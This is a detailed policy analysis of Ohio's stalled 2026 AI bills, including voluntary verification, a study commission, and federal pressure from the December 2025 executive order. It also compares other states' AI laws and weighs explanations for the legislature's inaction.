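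That could happen without any change to the bill. Insurers might refuse to cover unverified products, or an injured person's lawyer might tell a jury that a careful company would have had its product verified. Small developers would be hurt most, because they would find the fees and tests harder to afford. Lawmakers could address the lawyer's argument by adding to the bill that a lack of verification is not evidence of negligence. They should leave insurers free to ask for verification, since an insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to want a real inspection.

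Capture, in which verifiers come to serve the companies they check, is a more serious danger than compulsion. Those companies would probably pay the verifiers, as no one else has a strong reason to. A developer could then choose the verifier with the easiest tests, and a strict verifier could lose customers. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed.

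HB 628 has some defenses against this. The attorney general would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and require verifiers to report their funding sources. A verifier would lose its license if it stopped being independent. It would also lose its license if an approved system caused a "material harm" of the kind it was meant to prevent, unless the attorney general allowed it to fix the problem first.

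The last rule gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it is too blunt. A verifier that had approved 500 products could lose its business over a single accident, however good its tests were, and few competent organizations would want to take that risk. The rule also wouldn't help the woman in Canton, whose claim would still face the presumption because the app was approved when she was injured.

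### Voluntary checks or binding rules

Supporters of voluntary schemes have a good argument that a verifier could keep up with rapid changes in AI better than the legislature. A verifier could add a test for a new danger in weeks, while Ohio's legislature has struggled to pass even narrow AI bills in a two-year term. The verifier's staff would also probably know more about testing AI than legislators or most state employees do.

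The main argument for binding rules is that reckless developers can stay out of a voluntary scheme, which leaves ordinary law as the only check on them, as it is now. The developers likely to apply are the careful ones, who expect to pass and value the legal protection. However, binding rules can force small companies to pay for tests their products don't need, and a poorly drafted requirement can stay in force for years.

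Companies can choose whether to take part in HB 628's program, but the people their products injure have no such choice. The woman in Canton did not agree to give up a negligence claim, and may never have heard of the verifier. The bill must therefore be judged partly by how it changes her rights, and it takes too much from her. Lawmakers could keep the incentive by letting a company use its approval as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury could weigh against evidence of carelessness. For AI that gives medical advice or controls dangerous machinery, they could also require independent checks, with the state setting the minimum results and the verifiers competing over how to test for them.

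### House Bill 663: a commission to report in 2028

HB 663, by Cockley and Fischer, would postpone the choice between these approaches. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 663* page shows that the House referred the bill to Claggett's committee on 4 February 2026, so it is probably among the eight bills in the November reports. The sponsors disagree about HB 392, which Fischer wrote and Cockley voted against, but both want a broader group to examine AI policy. Cockley got the idea at an AI conference in Chicago, according to State Affairs' *Lawmakers pitch study panel to guide state AI regulations* (2026).

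The Artificial Intelligence Study Commission would have 15 unpaid members, as McKenzie (2026), in *H.B. 663 Bill Analysis*, sets out:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| State chief information officer and director of commerce, as co-chairs | 2 |
| Governor's appointees, from the AI industry, infrastructure, higher education, workforce development, consumers and local government | 6 |
| Appointees of the directors of public safety, education and agriculture | 3 |
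| Legislators, two from each party | 4 |

The commission would review how state and local governments oversee and use AI, then recommend a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for its use in Ohio. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 663* is unclear about whom the recommendations should cover. Its title refers only to AI "in state and local government", but its instructions for the report could also cover private companies.

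The commission would have to meet at least quarterly, report by 31 December 2028 and disband the next day. The report could arrive at the end of the next General Assembly, too late for that legislature to act on it. The bill would let the commission hold hearings on pending legislation and advise lawmakers earlier, and it would not stop them from passing AI laws in the meantime. But opponents of any AI bill in 2027 or 2028 could argue that the legislature should wait for the report.

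HB 663 requires the first meeting to take place by 30 January 2027, but a bill signed in December 2026 would normally take effect in March. Lawmakers would need to change the date or pass the bill as an emergency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The November election may have made the bill less attractive to Republicans, because 11 of the 15 seats would go to officials in Acton's administration or to people they or Acton appoint. The sponsors could offer the legislature more seats in a new version.

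Claggett's committee has already reported one bill to create a study commission, Workman's HB 650. Its Frontier Technologies and Quantum Commission would examine AI along with biotechnology, quantum technology and robotics. The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 650* lists Claggett as a cosponsor, and its *H. B. No. 650* records that the House has since passed the bill with cosponsors from both parties. The commission's deadline is 31 December 2026, according to Strohacker's analysis. A commission created this month would have almost no time to work, so lawmakers would have to extend the deadline for the bill to be useful.

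## Federal pressure on state AI laws, and what other states did

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state law, and Ohio had no major AI law to which it could apply. It could still affect Ohio's bills if legislators expected passing one to lead to a federal lawsuit or cost the state money. Colorado faced such a lawsuit in April 2026 and still enacted four AI laws that year.

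### How Washington can stop or deter a state law

Congress has the most power to stop a state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. If Congress barred states from regulating chatbots for three years, Ohio could not enforce HB 524 during that time, even if the legislature passed it.

A court can strike down a state law even if Congress has not acted. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily. Courts usually strike down laws that favor local companies over out-of-state ones, and usually uphold laws that treat them alike unless the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs the local benefits. Speaker Huffman is among those who have raised this argument.

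The argument has been weaker since 2023, when the US Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens. Most of the pork sold in California comes from other states, but the Court declined to treat the ban's effect on out-of-state farmers as enough to invalidate it. HB 524 would affect out-of-state companies in a similar way, since a California developer might retrain its model for the whole country to avoid penalties in Ohio. But the bill would apply equally to Ohio companies, and a judge would weigh the cost of retraining against the aim of preventing suicides. The developer would probably lose with this argument and would do better to argue that the bill restricts free speech.

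The federal government can also attach conditions to its funding. A state can keep its law by rejecting the conditions, but it then loses the money. Courts require the conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the funding, and an agency can't impose conditions that Congress hasn't authorized. Even a legally doubtful threat can influence legislators, because the state might wait years for a court to restore its funds.

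### What the December 2025 order directs

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructs federal agencies, not states. It directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Justice Department set it up in a memo of 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The task force can challenge a state law in court, but only a judge can block it.

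The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, a term the order doesn't define. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. The department still hadn't published the list by late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The list is supposed to cover existing laws, so a bill still in an Ohio committee could not be on it.

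A state with a law on the list could lose part of its money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created to extend high-speed internet. Officials expected states to spend about $21 billion less than the program's $42.45 billion on building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves 9 BEAD Plans, Promises Early 2026 Guidance on Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). The order targets this leftover money. Ohio's original share was about $794 million, so roughly $390 million would be at stake if the state underspent at the national rate.

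The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), has been slow to explain who can have the money. In March it postponed its guidance to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). The Commerce Department then repeatedly set and missed new deadlines (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026). States were still waiting on 30 September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Ohio's legislators therefore spent most of the year not knowing whether an AI law would cost the state anything.

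The order also directs every federal agency to determine whether it may put AI conditions on its discretionary grants, without requiring it to impose any. An agency could require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the grant. These conditions could affect Ohio more than the broadband rule because an agency could apply them to a new law without waiting for the Commerce Department's list.

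The child safety exception in Trump's executive order on state AI laws applies only to the legislation that the president's advisers must draft for Congress. That draft may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order's sections on lawsuits and funding do not exempt child safety laws. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the exception more broadly, saying that the order explicitly exempts child safety protections from "federal preemption efforts". The administration would probably still avoid suing over a child safety law, since the order also says that a national framework should protect children.

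### Why the order cannot repeal a state law

The Constitution ranks itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not executive orders. A president can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but cannot ban state AI laws when Congress has declined to do so. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given them that authority.

The order tries to use some of that authority by directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state law. By early July, the FTC had proposed a statement that a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

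A policy statement mainly tells companies how an agency interprets the law, and a court could reject that interpretation. The proposal concerns AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons, according to News From The States' *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). It would be a stretch to apply it to a law against chatbots that encourage suicide.

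### Preemption proposals in Congress

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, supporters failed to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill.

The 2026 proposals offered more regulation in return for preempting state laws. In June, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, require AI companies to take care to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

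Neither plan was close to becoming law at that point. Eleven AI bills had come out of committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills will expire, as Ohio's will.

The possibility of federal preemption is a weak reason for Ohio to wait. If Ohio passes HB 524 and Congress later preempts it, companies may have spent some money on compliance unnecessarily, but if Ohio waits and Congress never acts, the state will have gone without the law for years. A final federal bill could also leave room for HB 524 by preempting rules on how companies develop advanced models while letting states protect children who use chatbots.

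### The challenge to Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024, SB 24-205, to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring. On 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Its intervention was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

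The Justice Department based its claim on equal protection, not interstate commerce. It argued that Colorado was forcing companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial and other groups, while allowing some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Ohio's main AI bills have no comparable rule, so a federal victory on this claim would pose little threat to them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that xAI also argues the law violates the First Amendment. A ruling on that claim could affect HB 524, which would penalize companies for what their chatbots write.

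No such ruling is likely soon. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement at both sides' request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which focuses on transparency and consumers' rights. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit was only one reason for the change, since a state working group had proposed a narrower law on 17 March, as Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* explains.

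The pause also covers the replacement law, according to LawFuel. Weiser must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect. Once he does, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and the state can't penalize violations until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI uses all 28 days, and the judge rules against it immediately, enforcement could begin in mid-February.

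The rules were still a draft on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to give companies at least another year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the replacement may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. If so, the case could end without settling how far a state can regulate AI.

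### How exposed Ohio's bills would be

An Ohio bill would become a target only after the legislature passed it. The table shows how each bill would probably fare under the order.

| Bill | Covered by an exception? | Exposure if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| HB 786, AI-made CSAM | Yes, child safety | Very low |
| HB 663, study commission | Yes, for government use of AI | Very low, because it only makes recommendations |
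| HB 524, self-harm | Partly, because it also protects adults | Low |
| SB 163, CSAM, identity fraud and watermarks | Yes for images of children, no for most of the rest | Low for the crimes, moderate for watermarks |
| HB 813, AI labels | No | Moderate, because it compels disclosure |
| HB 469, personhood and liability | No | Moderate, because of developers' liability and incident reports |
| HB 185, likeness and deepfakes | Mostly no | Low |
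| HB 525, AI in therapy | Mostly no | Low, because it regulates licensed therapists |
| HB 579, health insurers | No | Low, because federal law generally leaves insurance to the states |
| HB 392, right to compute | Not needed | Very low, because it limits regulation |
| HB 628, voluntary verification | Not needed | Very low, because no company has to take part |

HB 524 would make companies change what their chatbots write, but a chatbot that urges someone to die isn't making a factual statement, so a ban on such messages would be hard to describe as a rule against "truthful outputs". The sponsors could limit the bill to minors to fit the child safety exception more closely. Adults would then lose the bill's protection, and the sponsors would gain little because the exception doesn't prevent lawsuits or funding cuts.

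The labeling rules in HB 813 and SB 163 fit the order's concerns better because they compel companies to disclose information. Even so, courts tend to be more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose a plain fact, such as that an image was made by AI. SB 163's provenance data requirement would be harder to defend because it requires more information and also covers text and audio.

HB 392 could even improve Ohio's standing with the administration. The order allows the Commerce Department to identify state laws that promote AI innovation, although it provides no reward for states that have them.

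### Ohio's objections and House Concurrent Resolution 31

Ohio legislators from both parties opposed federal preemption before Trump signed the order. In June 2025, Republican and Democratic members of Claggett's committee asked Ohio's US senators, Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted, to reject the ten-year moratorium, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Cockley, House Tech & Innovation Committee Urge Ohio Senators* (2025). That November, Claggett and Cockley were among 280 state lawmakers who signed a letter to Congress opposing the defense bill proposal. At least four other Ohio legislators, all Republicans, also signed, according to State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025).

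Claggett agreed with Trump in principle about having one national system "on some of the stuff", but he wanted Ohio to prepare its courts for crimes committed with AI. He said he would not "allow Ohioans to be damaged by AI in criminals' hands" without acting. Cockley objected that federal legislation would create problems for local communities, and she mentioned rising energy and water prices.

Cockley filed House Concurrent Resolution (HCR) 31 on 17 December 2025, six days after Trump signed the order. Republican Sen. Louis Blessing submitted a matching resolution in the Senate. Blessing told WDTN that legislators could hardly tell voters to wait for Congress: "We were elected, not hired." A spokesman for the Senate's Republican majority said the resolution represented Blessing's personal opinion, according to WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025). Justin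 Barnes of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce was more sympathetic to Trump's position and wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard", though he said states were justified in wanting to protect their citizens.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. C. R. No. 31* condemns any moratorium on state AI laws and urges Congress to keep one out of federal legislation. Its best argument is that states can respond quickly to new harms and adapt their laws to local needs. Its constitutional arguments are weaker. One is that the power to regulate AI belongs to the states because the Constitution doesn't explicitly give it to the federal government. But Congress can regulate AI through its power over interstate commerce, just as it can regulate airplanes, which the Constitution doesn't mention either.

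HCR 31 also calls executive orders that attempt to legislate AI policy "blatantly unconstitutional". That description would be true of an order that claimed to repeal state laws, but Trump's order mostly directs agencies to sue, publish and review. A court would be more likely to find fault with a particular funding condition than with the whole order.

The House sent HCR 31 to Claggett's own committee, which had not reported it by August 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Concurrent Resolution 31* page. The Senate version was in committee in February. HCR 31 would cost nothing and doesn't need the governor's signature, so Ohio could have adopted it without risking a lawsuit. But a vote would have forced Republicans to take a public position against a Republican president's order.

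### States that passed AI laws, and Oklahoma

States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, according to S&P Global. There is no full count for 2026 yet, but the order didn't stop states from legislating. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead*).

Colorado, the clearest example, replaced its discrimination law and also enacted three laws on subjects that Ohio's bills cover, according to the National Law Review.

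| Subject | Colorado law | Takes effect | Ohio bill still in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | HB 26-1263 | 1 January 2027 | HB 524 |
| AI in health insurance decisions | HB 26-1139 | 1 January 2027 | HB 579 |
| AI in psychotherapy | HB 26-1195 | 12 August 2026 | HB 525 |

Polis signed the chatbot law on 29 May (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). It goes well beyond HB 524. Companies will have to estimate users' ages, tell users that they are talking to AI, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They will also have to report to the attorney general every year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

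New York followed in October with its ban on unsafe chatbot features for children. Connecticut's new AI law began to apply on 1 October, and employers must disclose in layoff notices whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Mills also reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. That bill began as a plan, much like Ohio's HB 628, for state-approved private bodies to check AI systems.

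Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in all four of these states, so lawmakers there had little political reason to defer to Trump. Their laws show that a state can legislate under the order, but they are not evidence that Ohio's Republican majority felt free to do so.

Oklahoma is a closer parallel to Ohio because Republicans control both state governments. *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (Eger, 2026) reports that most attempts to regulate AI there stalled in the 2026 session. Trump's order may well have been a reason, as the headline suggests, but most bills on any subject fail in most legislatures, and Oklahoma's legislature must finish its regular session by the end of May. Ohio's legislators had until December and still passed none of their main AI bills.

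Republicans don't always oppose this kind of law. In June 2025, Texas's Republican governor signed a law that, among other things, bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm. The ban has a very similar aim to HB 524 but is narrower, because HB 524 doesn't require intent. The Texas law predates Trump's order by six months, so it doesn't show whether Texas would have passed it under the same pressure.

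A useful test would compare how many similar chatbot bills passed in a group of Republican-led states before and after the December 2025 order. If far fewer passed afterward, the order would be a likely cause. Oklahoma's record alone isn't enough to show this. Statements by the Ohio leaders who decided which bills got a vote would be better evidence about Ohio than any other state's record.

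## Why the bills did not move: the explanations tested

Ohio legislators have given five main reasons for the delay: unfinished drafting, the difficulty of the subject combined with doubts about federal law, the committee process, caution, and resistance from industry. A sixth possible reason is that time ran out before the December deadline. None of the six fully explains why the House held many hearings on AI bills but few votes. The record better fits the explanation that House leaders wanted other bills more, though no leader has given that reason.

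The table ranks the explanations from best to worst supported.

| Rank | Explanation | Who gave it | Support in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | House leaders had other priorities | No leader | Good, but it is an inference from what they did |
| 2 | The bills need more work | Claggett, November 2026 | Partial: the flaws are real, but few amendments have appeared |
| 3 | Industry resists regulation | Blessing, February 2026 | Partial: business groups slowed SB 163 in the Senate |
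| 4 | AI is difficult, and federal law may interfere | Huffman, May 2026 | Limited: legal risk did not stop other bills |
| 5 | Committees need time | McColley, May 2026 | Good for the Senate, poor for the House |
| 6 | Lawmakers should be cautious | Antonio, May 2026 | Weak: her party does not set the agenda |
| 7 | Time ran out | No leader | Weak: the House had SB 163 for six months |

### Claggett and the unfinished drafts

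Claggett is right that the bills need work. HB 524 does not define a violation, HB 469 defines an AI system's "owner" too broadly, and SB 163 could make a comedian who imitates a senator guilty of a felony. A chairman who sent the bills to the floor unchanged would leave these problems to the courts.

But many of the bills' flaws could be fixed with short amendments. One sentence would define a violation of HB 524, and another would protect parody under SB 163. The committee has shown that it can amend a bill and report it, as it did with HB 392.

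A year earlier, Claggett expected much more progress. He told State Affairs in November 2025 that his committee was reviewing about 15 AI-related measures and that many would get out of committee because "there's a lot of good ones". He also said that most of the AI bills had already been amended and would probably change again in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the House's record, which lists no amendments to HB 469 and none to HB 524 in its first four hearings. He may have been counting drafts that sponsors were still circulating.

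HB 469 is the best test of the drafting explanation, because Claggett controls both the text and the agenda. After the bill's third hearing, he told Evans that amendments were coming. One witness, Cory Scott, had suggested borrowing from the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require AI systems to disclose regularly that they aren't human. The Ohio House lists no later hearing on HB 469.

Claggett may have found the liability rules harder to fix than he expected, or learned that the bill lacked votes on the floor. Either would be a fair reason to wait, but he could have explained it publicly. The hearing on HB 524 scheduled for 8 December will provide a little more evidence. If the committee adopts a substitute text, that will show someone has been working on the drafting.

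### Huffman's doubts about the subject and the law

When Trau asked Speaker Huffman in May why nothing had moved, he said it was difficult for lawmakers "to wrap our heads exactly around" what they could do, according to WCPO. Many other legislators had said in February that AI was growing too fast for them to keep up, according to WYSU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026).

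Difficulty is a reasonable explanation for the delay to HB 628, which would create a new kind of private inspector, but a poor one for the delay to HB 786, which mostly adds AI-generated images of children to three existing crimes. If difficulty were the main obstacle, the simplest bills should have moved first, but the House committee that has HB 786 had not reported it by late July, while Claggett's committee reported the far more complicated HB 392.

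Huffman's second doubt was legal. He said that a state AI regulation is "not just going to be within the state of Ohio", and that Washington typically uses its power over interstate commerce to stop state laws that affect business. He also complained that the federal government had "far overreached" since Ohio became a state in 1803, so he seemed to resent federal power but expect it to prevail.

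The interstate commerce argument has been weak since the Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling, but Trump's executive order gave legislators a more practical worry. Some may also have thought the order was stronger than it is. State Affairs' *Sponsors, advocates laud AI chatbot proposal* (2026) described it as "preventing state governments from enforcing AI laws", which no executive order can do on its own. A legislator who believed this would have had little reason to pass HB 524.

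Blessing was less worried and was willing to test whether the administration would act. He told a Senate hearing in March that other states had passed AI laws and "it's been crickets from the White House", Evans reported. About a month later the Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado, so the risk was real by the time Huffman spoke in May.

Still, legal risk did not stop Ohio's Republicans when they wanted a bill badly enough. In November they sent DeWine a bill requiring a 24-hour waiting period for abortions. A judge had blocked the state's earlier waiting period in 2024, Buchanan explains, for infringing a constitutional amendment voters had passed in 2023. The comparison isn't perfect, since losing an abortion case would mainly cost the state legal fees, whereas an AI law might also cost it broadband money. But that threat hardly applies to a ban on AI-made child abuse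 material, which federal law already restricts. WCPO also thought such a ban probably wouldn't count as "onerous" under the order.

Governor DeWine wanted the state to act. "Ohio law needs real consequences," he said in his March address, and he asked for legal tools for county prosecutors and the attorney general. He also mentioned the senators behind SB 163, according to Evans. His support makes fear of a veto an unlikely explanation for the legislature's inaction. But a governor in his last year has limited influence over a legislature, even one his own party controls, and he cannot schedule its votes.

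### The Senate's process, and a Democrat's caution

McColley explained the delay in May by saying that committees "have their reasons for taking time on these bills". He supported a ban that would treat AI-made pornographic material like other obscene material and child pornography, and hoped for a result before the end of the year.

McColley's account describes his own chamber, the Senate, fairly well. The Judiciary Committee worked through a dispute over lawsuits in SB 163, and the Senate passed the bill in May.

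McColley's explanation that the committee process "needs to play out" doesn't work for the House, where HB 185 and HB 524 have each had five hearings and no committee vote. The process is supposed to end in a decision, and he doesn't explain why five hearings haven't produced one. But McColley doesn't run the House and may not have known why its bills were stuck.

Senate Minority Leader Nickie Antonio, a Democrat, gave the most cautious answer. She told Trau that legislators had to do their "homework" and avoid "knee-jerk responses", although she also wanted to "get in front of" dangers to children. That is sensible advice for a bill as broad as HB 469, but SB 163 was already about a year old when she gave it.

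Antonio's party is in the minority, so her caution could not have kept a bill off the agenda. House Minority Leader Dani Isaacsohn was more eager to act. According to the Ohio House, he praised states for trying to "be the adults in the room" while Washington did nothing.

If caution were widespread among Republicans, creating a study commission would have been the obvious response. This explanation has some support, because the House passed HB 650, which would study AI among other technologies. But HB 663, which would create a commission devoted to AI, has stayed in Claggett's committee.

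### Lobbying in Ohio and in other states

In February, Blessing said the "tech industry does not want to be regulated", WYSU reported. He had good reason to think so, because he was then in a dispute over SB 163.

Business lobbying against SB 163 is the clearest documented case of lobbying that delayed an Ohio AI bill. In March, Kevin Shimp of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce praised the bill's aims but opposed letting injured people sue. He warned senators that these lawsuits could "hinder economic growth" and that someone unfamiliar with an AI product might break the law by accident. The Ohio Alliance for Civil Justice, whose members include business and trade groups, took the same position. Evans reported that this dispute held up the bill and that nobody had publicly opposed its ban on AI-made child abuse material.

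The Senate then passed a compromise on those lawsuits. Lobbying delayed the bill and probably changed it, but did not stop it from passing the Senate. Both groups represent businesses far beyond the AI industry, and their main concern was lawsuits. Blessing's remark about "the tech industry" describes only part of this opposition.

The evidence on the House bills is thinner. TechNet, the technology trade group, opposed HB 469 at its third hearing, and the bill has not had a hearing since. The timing fits successful lobbying, but also Claggett's stated plan to rewrite the bill. The committee held further hearings on HB 185 even though the Motion Picture Association openly opposed it.

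There is almost no public sign of resistance to HB 524. State Affairs reported that the sponsors had heard from AI companies by February and that Mathews called the bill a "baseline regulation that industry understands and they welcome". A sponsor has an obvious reason to say this, and a company that welcomes a bill in a meeting with its sponsor may tell other legislators something different. Ohio requires lobbyists to report which bills they work on, and those reports could show which companies took an interest in HB 524, but not what they asked for.

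Other states offer better evidence of the industry's influence. OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), an NPR investigation by Katie McQue, found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills. Some of those bills became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots. States including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington introduced chatbot bills this year that were largely modeled on a 2025 California law, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

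NPR's findings are not evidence that companies quietly opposed HB 524 in Ohio. NPR described companies shaping bills so that they could pass without covering the companies' main products. HB 524 has not passed, and it has no exemption for popular chatbots. If Google or another company had rewritten it, its text would probably be quite different. Quiet opposition remains possible, because a company might prefer no law to one without exemptions.

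The Ohio Chamber supported HB 392 and HB 628, and neither has passed the House, which also counts against the idea that business groups controlled the House's AI agenda. Industry pressure might explain why restrictions on AI stalled, but not why the bills that business wanted also stalled.

### What the legislature passed after the election

After Amy Acton defeated Vivek Ramaswamy in the governor's race on 3 November, Republicans had about two months to pass bills while DeWine could still sign them, and they acted quickly.

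| Subject | What the bill would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion (two bills) | Require a 24-hour wait before an abortion; potentially ban prescribing abortion pills by telemedicine | Sent to DeWine on 18 November |
| Guns | Let people carry more weapons without a permit; lower the age for concealed carry from 21 to 18 | On its way to DeWine by 24 November |
| Schools | Allow teachers to cover the positive influence of "Judeo-Christian" values | Sent to DeWine by 2 December |
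| Attorney general | Restrict the office's authority | Passed by 3 December |

The schools bill is HB 486, the Charlie Kirk American Heritage Act. Critics say it will blur the line between church and state (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio bill weaving Christian teachings into schools off to Gov. DeWine*). In the same weeks, a budget bill grew from eight pages to 120 (Tobias and Zuckerman, 2026, *How an eight-page Ohio budget bill became a 120-page grab bag*).

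The abortion bills are the closest comparison for SB 163. Both had passed the House and needed only a committee vote and a floor vote in the Senate. On 18 November, a Senate committee sent them to the floor and the full Senate passed them hours later, according to Ingles. SB 163 has passed the Senate and has needed the same two votes in the House since May. The House could have passed the Senate's version in a day if it had wanted to.

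HB 524 is a harder case because it still has to pass both chambers, and by early December lack of time was a real obstacle. But the committee did not return to the bill until November, after holding its fourth hearing in March. Part of that gap was the summer recess. In June, WYSU reported that even the data center bill, which leaders were negotiating, was unlikely to see substantive action before November. Legislative leaders decide how long the recess lasts, so they were partly responsible for the shortage of time in December.

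Republicans had a sensible reason to put abortion and guns first. Acton would probably veto those bills, so they needed DeWine's signature. She would be much less likely to veto a bill against chatbots that encourage suicide, and legislators who support one can try again in January. This explains why AI came last in the lame-duck session, but not why the bills stalled the previous year, when nobody had to rush to pass legislation before a Democratic governor took office.

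### How an AI provision could join another bill

Legislators who wanted an AI law in December could still have used someone else's bill. The new crimes in SB 163, for example, could have become law this way:

1. Senate leaders choose a House bill on criminal law that has passed the House and is waiting in a Senate committee.
2. The committee adds the sections of SB 163 on AI-made images of children.
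3. The full Senate passes the amended bill.
4. The House votes on whether to accept the Senate's changes. If it does, the bill goes to DeWine.

This route would avoid Claggett's committee entirely. It would still need Huffman's cooperation for the House vote.

The main legal limit is Article II, Section 15, of the Ohio Constitution, under which "no bill shall contain more than one subject". Ohio courts generally allow a bill to cover several topics if they share a common purpose. Crimes involving AI-made images would fit easily into a bill on sexual offenses. HB 524 would be a bad fit for an abortion bill, and a court might well strike it out. Budget bills give legislators more room, but a provision with no real connection to state spending could still be challenged.

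Tobias and Zuckerman accuse Republicans of stretching the spirit of this rule by packing unrelated ideas into enormous bills. Legislators were therefore already combining unrelated measures in December, which is what adding an AI provision would have required.

Ohio has already used its state budget to pass an AI rule. The budget passed in the summer of 2025 required all K-12 schools to adopt an AI policy by mid-2026, according to Axios. The rule was modest and applied to schools rather than AI companies, but it became law while the separate AI bills were still pending.

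As of 6 December, there was no sign that lawmakers had added any of the main AI proposals to the 120-page budget bill or to the bills on abortion, guns and schools. A short provision could go unnoticed in a bill that long, and leaders still had about two weeks to add one to another bill.

Adding a provision to another bill doesn't guarantee it a majority. In June 2024, Rep. Bill Seitz, a Republican, tried to attach changes to Ohio's cannabis laws to an unrelated bill, and the House voted him down. His party had been divided over the issue for months, according to Ideastream's *Cannabis, delta-8 changes won't draw Ohio lawmakers back to Columbus early* (2024). AI-made child abuse material is a much less divisive subject. The Senate voted 30–0 for SB 163, the governor wants a law, and no group has publicly opposed that part of the bill. Leaders still had not attached it to another bill by early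 December, which is some of the best evidence that they did not consider the matter urgent.

### Data centers and a Democratic attorney general

Much of legislators' attention to AI went to data centers. HB 646, the data center bill that collapsed in June, would have created a separate class of electricity rates for data centers and regulated their water use. In November, all 18 Ohio communities that voted on whether to curb or ban data centers chose to do so, according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?*. Huffman then called HB 646 "a good bill" that might need some fine tuning, and McColley said everything legislators had discussed before was open for discussion again.

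Two other data center proposals were circulating that month. One, still a draft, could make it easier for utilities to take private land for infrastructure. The other would end the sales tax exemption for data centers, but it was unlikely to pass. Acton's election gave Republicans another reason to settle the rules soon, because she had campaigned for a moratorium on data centers that did not meet conditions on costs, union labor and the environment.

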